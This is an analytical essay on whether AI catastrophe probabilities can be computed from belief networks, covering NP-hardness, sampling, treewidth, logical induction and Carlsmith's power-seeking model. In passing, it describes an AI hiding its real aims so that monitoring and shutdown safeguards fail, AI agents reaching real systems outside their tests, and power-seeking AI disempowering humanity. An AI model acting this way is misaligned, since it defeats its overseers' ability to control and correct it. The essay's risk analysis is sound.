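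| *a* | *b* | *c* | *a* or *b* | not-*a* or *b* | not-*b* or *c* | All true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | holds | holds | holds | yes |
| true | true | false | holds | holds | fails | no |
| true | false | true | holds | fails | holds | no |
| true | false | false | holds | fails | holds | no |
| false | true | true | holds | holds | holds | yes |
| false | true | false | holds | holds | fails | no |
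| false | false | true | fails | holds | holds | no |
| false | false | false | fails | holds | holds | no |

The final claim is true in two rows out of eight, so its probability is 0.25. A fourth condition, "not-*b* or not-*c*", fails in exactly those two rows, so adding it lowers the probability of "all true" to 0. So anyone who can tell whether the final claim has a probability above zero can also tell whether the puzzle has a solution.

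The same recipe works for a puzzle of any size. With 100 coins and 400 conditions, the final claim would need an impossibly large table, because it would have 400 direct causes. We can avoid this by adding the conditions one at a time, with a claim that the first two hold, then a claim that the first three hold, and so on. If each condition mentions three coins, the network has about 900 claims, and none of them has more than three direct causes. An efficient program for Cooper's question would therefore solve all such puzzles efficiently, and computer scientists have proved that satisfiability is NP-hard. (The proof needs conditions with three parts, such as "*a* or not-*b* or *c*". Puzzles with two-part conditions like those in the example are easy, because "*a* or *b*" amounts to "if *a* is false, *b* is true", and a program can simply follow the chains of ifs.)

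A reader of Kinney's post asked why it should be hard to look up a probability when you already have the full probability distribution. The difficulty is that a belief network doesn't list that distribution. The tables for the 900 claims contain only about 5,000 numbers, and the probability of the final claim has to be computed from them as a sum over the 2¹⁰⁰ ways the coins can land.

People's beliefs about AI don't look much like coin puzzles, so Kinney needs a reason to think that questions about catastrophes are as hard as questions about arbitrary claims. He imagines a spreadsheet that identifies each claim only by a number and lists the probabilities linking it to the others. Nobody could tell from the spreadsheet which claims describe disasters, so an event's badness gives us no reason to expect its probability to be easy to compute. That seems right, but it shows only that a catastrophe's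 probability could be hard to compute, not that the probability of AI catastrophe is.

### Asking only about probabilities that matter

Hardly anyone needs to know whether the probability of AI catastrophe is exactly zero. Suppose the worst possible catastrophe would cost $1,000 trillion and the cheapest useful precaution costs $1 billion. By expected costs and benefits, even a precaution that eliminated the risk would be worth buying only if the probability were above one in a million. Below that probability, we can treat the catastrophe as if it were impossible.

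Kinney answers that this reply doesn't help. His Proposition 7 is that it is NP-hard to tell whether a probability exceeds a threshold *e*, for any *e* between 0 and 0.5. The proposition is true, but his proof looks faulty. It builds on a result from Shimony's *Finding MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard* (1994). In the form Kinney uses, the result is that it is NP-hard to tell whether some assignment of true or false to every claim has a probability above a given number.

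Kinney supposes that we have an efficient program for deciding whether a probability exceeds a threshold. He says we could use it to determine that either the event or its absence has a probability above *e*. From that result he infers that some complete combination is probable enough to answer Shimony's question with "yes". But we know without the program that the event or its absence has a probability of at least 0.5, because the two probabilities add up to 1. If the inference were sound, that version of Shimony's question would be trivial, since the answer would be "yes" for every network. The proof therefore gives us no reason to think that deciding thresholds is hard.

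A simple repair works. Take the coin puzzle and add one more coin, which lands heads with probability *e*. Then add a claim that is true if "all true" is true or the new coin lands heads. Its probability is

$$P(\text{new claim}) = e + (1 - e) \times P(\text{all true})$$

which is above *e* if the puzzle has a solution and exactly *e* if it doesn't. With *e* = 0.01, the three-condition puzzle gives 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.25 = 0.2575, and the four-condition puzzle gives 0.01. An efficient program for thresholds would therefore solve satisfiability, and the repaired proof covers every threshold below 1, not just those below 0.5.

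Kwisthout (2011) uses the same fair-coin trick in *Most Probable Explanations In Bayesian Networks* to explain PP, the class of problems that an efficient coin-tossing program can answer correctly with a probability above one half, however slightly. A typical example asks whether a set of conditions holds in more than half of all combinations of true and false claims. The program can pick a combination at random and answer "yes" if the conditions hold in it. But with 100 claims, the margin above half could be as small as one combination in 10³⁰, and the program would have to run an impractically large number of times before anyone could trust the majority of its answers.

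The threshold question is PP-complete, which means that it belongs to PP and is at least as hard as every other problem in PP (Donselaar, *Probabilistic Parameterized Polynomial Time*, 2018). PP includes all of NP, and computer scientists assume that it is strictly larger (*Motivating explanations in Bayesian networks using MAP-independence*, 2022). Kinney says that his argument would no longer apply if P turned out to equal NP. He is right about the question of whether a probability is above zero, but as far as anyone knows, the threshold question could remain intractable even if P equals NP.

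So thresholds don't make the exact problem any easier, but the repaired proof shows that the difficulty comes from detecting tiny differences. If a puzzle with 100 coins has a single solution, the new claim has a probability of 0.01 plus about 10⁻³⁰. A program for thresholds has to detect that difference, even though no sensible decision could depend on it. For someone who wants to know whether a risk is above 1%, learning that it is extremely close to 1% would be enough.

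### What random sampling can do

A simple method gives approximate answers. We start with the claims that have no causes and use random numbers to make each one true or false with the probability in its table. We then do the same for the claims that these influence, using the row of each table that fits what has happened so far, and continue until every claim is settled and we have one imaginary history. In the three-claim chain, somebody builds the AI in about 60% of such histories, people lose control in about 20% of those, and so on. If we generate many histories, the share that end in catastrophe will be close to the probability of catastrophe.

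Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives a number of histories that is always enough. To come within a margin *m* of the right answer, with a probability of at most *d* of missing it, we need

$$n = \frac{\ln(2/d)}{2m^2}$$

histories. For a margin of 0.01 and 95% confidence, this is ln 40 / 0.0002, or about 18,400. The size of the network doesn't appear in the formula. Each history takes longer to generate in a larger network, but only in proportion to its size, so 18,400 histories are enough for three claims or for 900, however tangled the arrows are. For a 100-coin puzzle with a single solution, the method would almost certainly give 0. That is the wrong answer to Cooper's question, but it is well within 0.01 of the true probability.

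Kinney replies that precision gets expensive. To halve the margin, we need four times as many histories. If a margin of 0.05 takes 1 minute, then 0.025 takes 4 minutes and 0.0001 takes about 174 days. (The 1 minute is arbitrary, as one of his readers pointed out. It depends on the computer and the network, and only the ratios matter.)

Someone whose beliefs imply a risk of about 5% doesn't need the 174-day calculation. With a margin of 0.01, which takes 25 minutes on the same scale, she can already learn that the risk is somewhere around 4% to 6%. She would need the 174 days for a risk of one in 10,000, because a margin of 0.01 couldn't distinguish that risk from zero or from one a hundred times as large.

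Even then, 174 days is too pessimistic, because Hoeffding's formula has to allow for probabilities near one half, where random scatter is much greater than it is for rare events. One alternative is to keep generating histories until 100 of them have ended in catastrophe. The resulting estimate will usually be within about 20% of the true probability. This takes around 2,000 histories if the probability is 5%, 100,000 if it is the sceptics' 0.001, and a million if it is one in 10,000. A computer that generates a thousand histories a second gets through a million in 17 minutes. Computing time only becomes a serious problem for much smaller risks. At one in a billion, the same computer would need about three years.

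If the probability is zero, the hundred catastrophes never occur. Dagum and Chavez (1993) point out in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks* that, in general, the required number of samples is finite only if the probability isn't zero, and that finding out whether it is zero is NP-hard. But a person who sees no catastrophe in a million histories can stop and conclude, with 95% confidence, that her beliefs imply a probability below about three in a million.

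### What changes when there is evidence

So far the calculation has only run from causes to effects. Kinney points out that people also want to update their probabilities when they observe the world, and sampling can fail badly at this.

The obvious method is to generate histories as before and throw away those that don't match the evidence. If the evidence had a probability of one in a thousand, about 999 of every thousand histories are thrown away. With 30 pieces of evidence, each with an even chance given those before it, only about one history in a billion matches.

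Cleverer methods exist, but none is efficient for every network unless some widely held conjectures are false. Huggins describes Paul Dagum and Michael Luby's 1993 proof that even approximating a probability is NP-hard once we condition on evidence. The result also means that using random numbers almost certainly doesn't help.

The coin puzzle shows why evidence makes such a difference. Suppose an alarm always rings if "all true" is true, and otherwise rings by accident with a probability of 1 in 1,000. We hear it ring. With the three original conditions, the probability that they all hold is now

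$$\frac{0.25}{0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.001} \approx 0.997$$

With the fourth condition added, the alarm can only have rung by accident, so the probability is 0. In a puzzle with 100 coins, the conditions may hold with a probability of only 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so an accidental ring has to be even less likely, say 2⁻¹¹⁰. The answer is then above 0.99 if the puzzle has a solution and 0 if it doesn't. Anyone who could get within 0.4 of the right answer could therefore tell whether the puzzle has a solution.

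This supports Kinney much better than the threshold result does, because solving a puzzle by means of a threshold may require detecting a probability difference of 10⁻³⁰. With a single piece of evidence, the difference can be between almost certain and impossible, which matters for a decision. Approximating the answer doesn't remove the difficulty, since finding a good enough explanation is also NP-hard for any reasonable meaning of "good enough". Kwisthout therefore calls the common argument that people get round the hardness of inferring causes by approximating "fundamentally flawed".

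However, the alarm example uses an absurdly small probability as well as zeros and ones. Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, state that the hardness result holds for networks that may contain conditional probabilities arbitrarily close to 0. They also found an efficient method for networks without such extremes. Roughly, as Huggins explains, a claim's probability must not be too many times higher in one row of its table than in another. The three-claim chain breaks this rule, because losing control has a probability of 0.2 in one row and 0 in the other. Changing the 0 to 0.01 makes the ratio 20, which is acceptable. Somebody who thinks that very little about AI is certain would probably want to make that change anyway. But each further piece of evidence can multiply the number of samples the method needs.

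Kinney objects to the 1997 method because it assumes from the start that every combination of claims has a positive probability. Longtermists who assume this cannot dismiss any harm as impossible. To avoid spending without limit on tiny risks, they have to argue that harms have an upper limit and that precautions have a minimum cost. This commitment is significant but not unreasonable, and people who weigh preventing AI catastrophe against other uses of money make it all the time.

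Many updates are easy to compute. If somebody builds the highly capable AI in the first claim of the chain, we replace the 0.6 with 1, and the probability of catastrophe becomes 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. Updating gets hard when the evidence is a distant effect of many uncertain causes and we have to reason backwards. When AI agents reached real systems outside their tests in 2026, the explanation could have been careless security, flawed training or both, and each has different implications for whether people will lose control. We can still work through three explanations, but we might not be able to work through a hundred that interact.

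### Worst cases and actual beliefs

NP-hardness is about the worst case. If P does not equal NP, every program that answers Cooper's question is slow on some networks, but we can infer very little from that about any particular network. A single network can't be NP-hard, because a program could have its answer built in.

NP-hard problems that arise in practice usually have some structure that a program can exploit. Finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities is NP-hard, but *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay about what complexity theory implies for the power of AI systems, mentions that people have solved it exactly for 85,900 cities. For 1,904,711 cities, they found a tour within 0.05% of the best possible length. Engineers routinely run programs that solve satisfiability problems when they check software for security flaws.

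One reader of Kinney's post took the objection further, arguing that no forecaster uses a network that is too messy to compute, because she couldn't get a number out of it. The reader concluded that the crucial question is whether the simple, tractable models forecasters do use predict well, and that Kinney's theorem has no bearing on this. Kinney replied that people can work out what their beliefs imply about some systems they understand well, as a tennis player does when she returns a serve. But Kinney added that when someone gives an event a positive probability, it may still conflict with her other beliefs about the world, if those were all spelled out.

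Both have a point. A person can easily find out her own credence, as another commenter observed, by asking herself how confident she is. She can't compute whether that credence is coherent with everything else she believes. But the same is true of her credences about tomorrow's weather and the next election, and people don't treat that as a reason to ignore forecasts of either.

We may therefore have to give up complete coherence as a standard. According to the Dutch book argument, an incoherent person can lose money for certain. But a bookmaker has to find the incoherence before he can exploit it, and if it lies deep in a tangled network, he can't compute it either. Scott Garrabrant and his colleagues built on this idea in a theory of reasoning called logical induction. As Kinney reads it, an inconsistency counts as a fault only if somebody could exploit it in polynomial time (that is, efficiently).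 He admires the theory but is nervous about acting on it. If nobody can efficiently compute whether a person's beliefs imply a positive probability of catastrophe, then under the theory she is as free to choose zero as any other number.

That worry carries some weight for a person who can rely only on coherence. Most people who give AI catastrophe a probability can also point to evidence and arguments, good or bad, for their particular judgements.

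Kinney's other answer is that we need scientific grounds for using one group of networks and ignoring the rest. Climate scientists have such grounds, but he doubts that anyone has them for AI. He adds that AI catastrophe, like most disasters that longtermists discuss, involves things larger than particles and smaller than planets, a range in which accurate scientific predictions are harder to make. So before society makes massive sacrifices to prevent something that has never happened, he wants a "demonstrably tractable model" of how it would come about.

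Taken literally, this demand is easy to meet, since the three-claim chain is demonstrably tractable. Kinney wouldn't be satisfied with it, though. When a commenter suggested using a small network of subjective judgements, he agreed that the calculation would be easy but didn't see how such a network could justify its resulting credences. This is a serious objection, but it is the older complaint that the inputs lack support, which is separate from computational complexity.

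### Extinct by 2100, or not

Another commenter argued that it isn't hard to tell whether AI catastrophe has a positive probability. We can divide all the ways this century could go into those in which AI has driven humanity extinct by 2100 and those in which it hasn't, and it would be absurd to give either group a probability of zero. Election forecasters similarly care only about who wins, even though a candidate could be standing in infinitely many places at 10 p.m. on election night and the probability of any exact position may well be zero.

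Kinney replied that even a very large group of possibilities can have a probability of zero. If a fair coin is tossed forever, there are infinitely many possible sequences with only finitely many heads, but together they have a probability of zero because in each of them every toss after some point lands tails. Forecasters can give both candidates in an election a positive probability because they understand how votes produce a winner and can estimate turnout and vote shares. Kinney doesn't think we understand AI nearly as well.

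The coin example shows that sorting possibilities into two groups isn't enough to give both a positive probability. But we know one group in that example has a probability of zero because mathematicians can prove it from the facts that the coin is fair and the tosses never end. Nobody has a comparable proof that AI catastrophe can't happen. A person who gives catastrophe a probability of zero without such a proof is claiming to be certain, and no evidence could change her mind.

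Suppose instead that she is 90% confident that some undiscovered law of nature rules out AI catastrophe, and gives catastrophe a probability of 0.01 if there is no such law. Her overall credence is then 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, the same as the sceptics' median. Her uncertainty is enough to put her credence above zero, even if she doesn't understand AI well.

Kinney objects to this kind of averaging. Her other beliefs might imply, in a way she can't compute, that the probability is zero, and then 0.001 would contradict them. But they might just as well imply a positive probability, which zero would contradict. She has to choose a number, and wrongly choosing zero is worse, because evidence can lower 0.001 if it is too high but can't raise a probability of zero.

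Kinney also fears that if we assign a positive probability to every event we can imagine, we will spend more and more on preventing less and less probable catastrophes. A commenter suspected that this was his real objection, and that the complexity results were secondary. Kinney answered that those results make the problem worse, because a tiny probability may also be inconsistent with the person's other beliefs. But this problem concerns extremely small probabilities, so it gives someone with a credence of 0.25 no reason to doubt that number. Even 0.001 is far above the range where such worries usually start. His critics have established that the probability is above zero, but that doesn't help anyone choose between 0.001 and 0.25.

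### The drowning child

Kinney thinks effective altruists should go back to helping people who are in danger now. He cites the philosopher Peter Singer's example of a child drowning in a shallow pond. Anyone passing by ought to wade in and save the child, even if it ruins their clothes. According to Kinney, this duty doesn't depend on how well we can predict the future, because the child is drowning right in front of us and we can be confident that we can save them.

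A commenter replied that if the argument defeats longtermism, it also defeats the case for saving the child. Someone who wants to do the most good would have to compare all the consequences of saving the child with those of not saving it, including whatever the child and its descendants go on to do. That comparison is no easier to compute than the probability of AI catastrophe. Some moral rules that have nothing to do with maximizing good raise the same problem. If it is wrong to do anything with a positive probability of killing someone, a person would have to solve Cooper's problem to know whether they may drive to work.

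Kinney answered a shorter version of this objection by saying that we should be sceptical when someone assigns a positive probability to an event that has never happened, without a well-worked-out model of the process behind it. He thinks this is more typical of long-term predictions. His advice is sensible, but it doesn't rely on complexity theory. People have pulled many children out of shallow water, so a rescuer has plenty of experience to support her belief that wading in will work. She acts on that belief and a few others, without using the rest of her network of beliefs.

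If a rescuer may ignore the remote consequences of saving a child, a forecaster may leave some claims out too. Kinney could respond that the remote consequences don't matter much to the rescuer, since nearly everyone would think she ought to save the child whatever its great-grandchildren might do. The forecaster has to be more careful, because a claim she ignores might be the one on which catastrophe depends. In a short chain of claims, she can check this in seconds by adding the missing claim and multiplying again, but finding out what probability to give that claim is much harder.

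## Do small, sparse networks escape the difficulty?

A forecaster who can't compute with her whole web of beliefs can use a much smaller network instead. One reader of Kinney's post suggested doing this for AI catastrophe. The network would be sparse, meaning each claim depends directly on only a few others, and its numbers would be subjective judgements. The reader compared this to forecasting whether Alexander Lukashenko will remain president of Belarus. Nobody can learn every relevant fact about Belarus, but a forecaster can look up how long similar dictators have stayed in power and adjust for what she knows about Lukashenko.

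The reader kaarel, who argued that no forecaster uses a network too messy to compute, thinks people already work this way. That is true of anyone who got their number from a model, but some people say "10%" because it feels right or because a colleague said it. Kinney's rough guess is that good forecasters do something like random sampling in their heads, imagining many ways events could go and noticing how often each outcome comes up.

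Kinney accepts that a sparse network can include AI catastrophe and still be easy to compute. He denies that this justifies the resulting number.

### Removing one claim at a time

Thirty yes-or-no claims have 2³⁰ possible combinations of true and false, just over a billion. Without a network, a person would have to give a probability to each combination. A network reduces this to one probability per claim for each true-or-false combination of that claim's direct causes. Three direct causes have eight combinations, so if no claim has more than three, she needs at most 30 × 8 = 240 numbers. At a minute per number, that takes four hours, while a billion numbers would take about 2,000 years.

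A sparse network can also make the calculation shorter. Here is a chain of four claims, again with invented numbers.

| Claim | Probability if the previous claim is true | Probability if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Someone builds highly capable autonomous AI | 0.6 (no previous claim) | – |
| Companies put AI in charge of important systems | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| People lose control of important systems | 0.2 | 0.02 |
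| AI catastrophe | 0.3 | 0.01 |

This chain has no zeros, so catastrophe can happen in eight ways, one for each combination of the first three claims. We could work out all eight probabilities and add them up, but it is quicker to remove the claims one at a time:

- Removing the first claim gives the probability that companies put AI in charge: 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.46.
- Removing the second gives the probability that people lose control: 0.46 × 0.2 + 0.54 × 0.02 = 0.1028.
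- Removing the third gives the probability of catastrophe: 0.1028 × 0.3 + 0.8972 × 0.01 ≈ 0.040.

Each removal takes two multiplications and an addition. Once we have the 0.46, we no longer need the 0.6, because the first claim affects the later ones only through the second. A chain of thirty claims takes 58 multiplications this way, whereas the other method requires listing more than 500 million combinations.

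Adding evidence makes the calculation only slightly harder. Suppose we learn that people have lost control of important systems and want to know whether companies had put AI in charge of them. The two products in the second step were 0.092 and 0.0108, so the probability that companies had done so is 0.092 / (0.092 + 0.0108), or about 0.89. In a chain, we can reason backwards exactly and with little computation, whereas random sampling can fail badly when there is evidence. We can do the same in a tree, where each claim has at most one direct cause but can have many effects.

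### Treewidth

A network can be hard to compute with even when each claim has few direct causes. The networks in Cooper's proof, which encode logic puzzles, can be built so that no claim has more than three direct causes, yet nobody knows an efficient method that works for all of them. They are hard because many overlapping paths connect their claims.

Removing a claim requires a table that covers every remaining claim it is linked to, and afterwards those claims are all linked to one another. The order of removal therefore greatly affects how large the tables get. Suppose a recession could bankrupt any of twenty companies. If we remove the recession first, we need a table with about a million entries, one for each combination of companies that fail or survive. If we remove the companies first, each table is tiny, because each company is linked only to the recession.

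Treewidth measures how tangled a network is. To find it, we ignore the direction of the arrows and link any two claims that are direct causes of the same claim. We then remove the claims one at a time. Before removing each claim, we count the claims it is linked to and link them all to each other. The treewidth is the largest of these counts when we choose the order of removal that makes it as small as possible. A chain or a tree has a treewidth of 1. Each increase of 1 roughly doubles the size of the largest table we need.

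One example of a tangled network is a 30-by-30 grid of 900 claims, with arrows into each claim from the one above it and the one to its left. No claim has more than two direct causes, so a person could describe the whole network with fewer than 3,600 numbers. But its treewidth is at least 30, so removing claims one at a time would require a table with more than a billion entries. For a chain of 900 claims, the same method would never require more than a few numbers at once.

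A mildly tangled network is still manageable. Judea Pearl, who did much to develop belief networks, suggested finding a few claims that, once we know whether they are true, let us treat the rest of the network as a tree. We can then do an easy calculation for each combination of true and false among those claims and combine the results. This takes 32 easy calculations for five such claims and about 10¹⁵ for fifty.

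Johan Kwisthout, Hans Bodlaender and Linda van der Gaag proved in 2010 that if a program must accept any numbers in the tables and give exact answers, it can be efficient only on networks whose treewidth stays below some fixed limit. Their proof assumes the exponential time hypothesis, a widely believed conjecture that the time needed to solve logic puzzles like Cooper's grows exponentially with the number of claims in them. This assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP. Some tangled networks can still be easy. If every row of a table has the same probability, for instance, the arrows into that claim have no effect and we can delete them.

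Computing the answer is not a serious obstacle for a forecaster who fills in a small network by hand, whatever the network's treewidth. Thirty true-or-false claims have only about a billion combinations, and an ordinary computer can work through those in minutes, even if every claim is linked to every other.

The difficulty could still be an obstacle for a forecaster who reasons from everything she believes, and Kinney's guess about sampling doesn't explain how she could do that. Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and Iris van Rooij made a similar point about cognitive science in 2011. Because approximation is also intractable in general, researchers who model the mind as following Bayes' rule can't just say that the brain approximates. They have to identify what makes the problems people face easier than the worst case, and prove that this makes them easy enough for the brain to finish in time. Low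 treewidth is one candidate. So if good forecasters do work out what their beliefs imply, the beliefs they use are probably simple in some such way, as kaarel supposes. But forecasters might instead be reaching numbers that don't follow from their beliefs.

### Does an easy calculation justify the answer?

Kinney doesn't see how anyone could justify the credences in a sparse network well enough to make a costly bet on them. He considers intelligence and the interactions of intelligent creatures a very complex system that "requires elaborate, careful modeling before we can make meaningful predictions". He adds that people can infer the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe from their beliefs only with specific classes of models, so he demands a tractable model before anyone makes a massive sacrifice.

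A reader suggested that Kinney was an externalist about justification, and he agreed. Suppose a man reads the temperature from a broken thermometer that he has every reason to trust. An internalist would say his belief is justified, because it fits the reasons available to him. An externalist would typically say it isn't, because the thermometer is unreliable whether he knows it or not. Kinney thinks much longtermist reasoning is internalist. An externalist would typically say that a probability from a network of untested judgements is justified only if the network is reliable, which nobody has checked.

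They also disagreed about what evidence could support a particular input. The reader who proposed the sparse network argued that machines could in principle do every job better than people, because we could scan the brains of exceptional people and run the copies faster. Kinney replied that we can imagine many things that turn out to be physically impossible, such as making an object that moves at the speed of light go a little faster. He claimed only that we don't know whether fast brain copies are possible. A sparse network can represent this doubt as one more claim with its own probability, but the arithmetic works equally well with 0.5 or 0.95 and gives no reason to prefer either.

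A low treewidth guarantees that we can compute a network's answer, but not that the answer follows from the person's other beliefs or is accurate.

A network can obey all the rules of probability and still conflict with beliefs outside it. Suppose the woman who gave the 0.6 in the four-claim chain also thinks there is a 50% chance that governments will ban highly capable autonomous AI. She puts the probability that somebody will build it at 0.1 if there is a ban and 0.7 if there isn't. Together, these beliefs imply a probability of 0.4 (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7), not 0.6. With 0.4 in the first row, the probability of catastrophe falls from 0.040 to 0.034. She can easily find and fix this conflict, but she can't check for every conflict of this kind.

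She could have accounted for the ban without adding it to the network, by putting 0.4 in the first row. For any large network, there is a small one that gives the same answers about the few claims she cares about, although it may need extra arrows. Each number in the small network is an average over everything she left out. Calculating those averages from the large network may be the kind of intractable problem that Kinney describes, so in practice she guesses them. A small network therefore makes the arithmetic easy, but most of the difficulty remains in choosing the inputs.

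Accuracy is a separate problem. Someone who is certain that AI can never cause a catastrophe could be wrong even though their beliefs are perfectly consistent. A small network can help because other people can see which number they disagree with and look for evidence about it. But the evidence has to come from outside the network, and kaarel and Kinney mostly agree that this is what matters.

### What a missing arrow assumes

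Leaving out an arrow is also a judgement about the world. Suppose no chain of arrows leads from either of two claims to the other, and no third claim influences both. In that network, learning that one claim is true doesn't change the probability of the other. This independence assumption can affect the answer more than any single number in the tables.

Suppose an AI company has two safeguards: a program that monitors the AI and an emergency shutdown. A forecaster thinks each has a 0.22 chance of failing when the company needs it. If she draws no connection between them, the probability that both fail is 0.22 × 0.22, or about 0.048.

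Now suppose that both safeguards are much more likely to fail if the AI is hiding its real aims. She gives that a probability of 0.2. If it is true, each safeguard fails with a probability of 0.9, and if it is false, with a probability of 0.05. Each safeguard taken alone still fails with a probability of 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.22, but the probability that both fail is now

$$0.2 \times 0.9^2 + 0.8 \times 0.05^2 = 0.164$$

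which is more than three times as high. The error grows with the number of safeguards:

| Number of safeguards | All fail, without the common cause | All fail, with the common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.048 | 0.164 |
| 5 | 0.0005 | 0.118 |

With five safeguards, the probabilities that all of them fail differ by a factor of about 230, nearly as much as the medians of the sceptics and the worried forecasters do. Two people could agree exactly on how reliable each safeguard is and still disagree by that much. If a forecaster knows nothing about how the failures are connected, the probability that all five fail could be anywhere from 0 to 0.22.

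Adding the common cause in this example takes only one extra claim, with an arrow to each safeguard. The network is still a tree, so the calculation stays simple. The forecaster may leave the claim out simply because she didn't think of it. The difficulty grows if there are many common causes, such as commercial pressure, shared software or a race between countries, each affecting a different mix of safeguards. Every added arrow doubles the rows in the table of the claim it points to, so she has more probabilities to estimate, and the treewidth may rise as well.

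A common cause can also make the outlook better. kaarel imagines two people who both give humanity a 0.5 chance of surviving AI. For one of them, survival depends on something like a coin toss. The other thinks making AI do what people intend is equally likely to be very easy or very hard, with a 0.99 chance of survival if it is easy and a 0.01 chance if it is hard. Suppose we extend the example to two companies that each face this problem, and humanity survives only if both succeed. If each company's success depends on a separate coin toss, the probability of survival is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If both face the same unknown difficulty, it is 0.5 × 0.99² + 0.5 × 0.01², or about 0.49. Asking the two people only for their original probability of survival would not reveal this difference, because both would say 0.5.

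Researchers can make the same mistake when they combine the answers of several experts. Suppose one expert gives 0.9 to each of two steps towards catastrophe and another gives 0.1 to each. Multiplying each expert's answers gives 0.81 and 0.01, which average 0.41. Averaging the answers for each step first and then multiplying gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. kaarel saw signs of this in an estimate of AI risk that mixed different experts' answers to successive questions. Multiplying one expert's answers together tended to give a larger number than multiplying answers from different experts, which suggested that people who gave a high answer to one question tended to give high answers to the others.

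### Forgiving the inconsistencies that nobody can find

Nobody can check all their beliefs for conflicts, so a workable standard has to allow some conflicts. Logical induction, the theory Garrabrant and his colleagues published in 2016, allows them in a precise way.

Garrabrant and his colleagues imagine a market that opens every day, forever, and sells tickets on mathematical statements. A ticket pays $1 if its statement is true, so its price can be read as the probability that the statement is true. A separate program slowly proves one statement after another. The traders are also programs, and each must run in polynomial time. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount while its possible winnings grow without limit, where "possible" means compatible with what has been proved so far. Garrabrant and his colleagues designed an algorithm that sets prices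 so that no such trader can exploit the market.

For example, suppose the market sells tickets for 20 cents that each pay $1 if a particular digit of π is 7, and the digits are too far along for it to compute in time. As far as anyone can tell, about one digit in ten is a 7, so a trader who sells a thousand tickets on different digits at that price would collect $200 and pay out about $100. The trader could do this again and again, so an algorithm that resists exploitation has to bring its prices close to 10 cents.

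Garrabrant and his colleagues proved that their algorithm's credences converge and, in the limit, obey the rules of probability. If an efficient program can write down a pattern among statements, the algorithm also learns to predict that pattern, often long before it could work out the individual answers. But at any given moment its credences may contradict one another, since an efficient trader can't profit from a contradiction that it doesn't have time to find. A standard that ruled out these contradictions would require a reasoner to see every consequence of her beliefs at once.

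Kinney worried that a person acting on this theory who can't compute whether her beliefs imply a positive probability of catastrophe may choose zero as freely as any other number. A further rule could require her always to choose a positive number, but that brings back his fear of spending more and more on less and less probable disasters.

The reader who proposed the sparse network objected that someone who chose zero would lose money. She should be willing to give away tickets that pay out if the catastrophe happens, and whoever took them would profit as soon as she raised her credence. In the long run, the theory supports this objection. If a statement's price stayed at zero forever and nobody could disprove it, a trader could take one free ticket every day, risking nothing while its possible winnings grew without limit.

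But this guarantee applies only to the long run. The theory allows any finite period of bad prices, even a thousand years, because a trader can make only a limited profit from it. An AI catastrophe would happen at most once, and people have to decide now what to do about it. Kinney is therefore right that the theory is too permissive for this purpose, and he could have made a stronger claim, because someone who passes the test with a credence of zero today could also pass it with 0.001, 0.25 or 0.9.

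### Is ignorance a reason to say 50%?

The same reader also suggested giving a claim a probability of 50% when it is practically impossible to know whether it is true. This is a version of the principle of indifference, which gives equal probabilities to alternatives when we have no reason to favour any of them.

Kinney replied that the principle is meant for alternatives we know nothing about. In his example, the person's beliefs already determine whether the probability of catastrophe is zero or positive, but she can't compute which. If she gives each alternative a weight of one half and averages them, her credence in catastrophe will be positive, so his objection that her other beliefs may imply zero still applies.

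This objection seems too strong, because it would also rule out sensible answers in mathematics. The definition of π settles whether its 10⁴⁰th decimal digit is even, so the rules of probability require a credence of 0 or 1. Yet 0.5 is the reasonable credence for anybody who can't compute the digit. If we measure error by the squared distance from the truth, 0.5 has an error of 0.25 whatever the digit is. A guess of 0 or 1 has an error of 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong, so its expected error is 0.5. A credence can therefore contradict what a person's beliefs imply and still be the best one she can choose.

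Even so, the principle doesn't give her a probability of catastrophe. The 50% applies to the claim that her beliefs imply a positive probability, and she still has to estimate how large that probability would be. An estimate of 0.002 would make her credence in catastrophe 0.5 × 0.002 = 0.001, the sceptics' median, while an estimate of 0.5 would make it 0.25, the worried group's median.

The 0.5 for the digit of π also has support that her 50% lacks. People have computed trillions of digits of π, and about half are even, but nobody has a record of how often tangled beliefs about unprecedented disasters turn out to imply a positive probability.

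## What do the networks built for AI catastrophe show?

A few people have published small networks about AI catastrophe with a probability on every step. Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, built the one that others have copied most. His *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) sets out six premises that together lead to a catastrophe by 2070. For *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), the health economist Alex Bates searched two online forums for models that stated every step and its probability. The search found eleven, all of them Carlsmith's model or his reviewers' versions of it.

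### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith writes about what he calls APS systems. These are AI systems that outperform the best humans at some task that brings power, such as scientific research or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could gain from power over people. He gives each premise a probability, assuming all the earlier ones are true.

| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Probability if the earlier premises are true | Probability that every premise so far is true |
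|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Building ones that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that will, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use do seek power in this way and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
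| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He defines an existential catastrophe, roughly, as an event that drastically lowers the value of the futures open to humanity. The last premise is therefore partly a moral judgement, and someone who expects AI systems to create a good future could reject it. This report's definition of an AI catastrophe already includes the permanent disempowerment of most of humanity, so the comparable figure is 5.4%.

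None of the six inputs is a measurement. The 65% for building APS systems is Carlsmith's forecast, informed by his colleagues' investigations and expert opinion. He puts the incentives at 80% rather than higher because people might do most tasks with collections of specialized tools that don't plan. He gives only a 40% chance that the damage grows into permanent disempowerment because $1 trillion in damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still very far from the end of human power. These are sensible reasons for a number to be fairly high or fairly low, but they can't justify choosing 40% over 25%.

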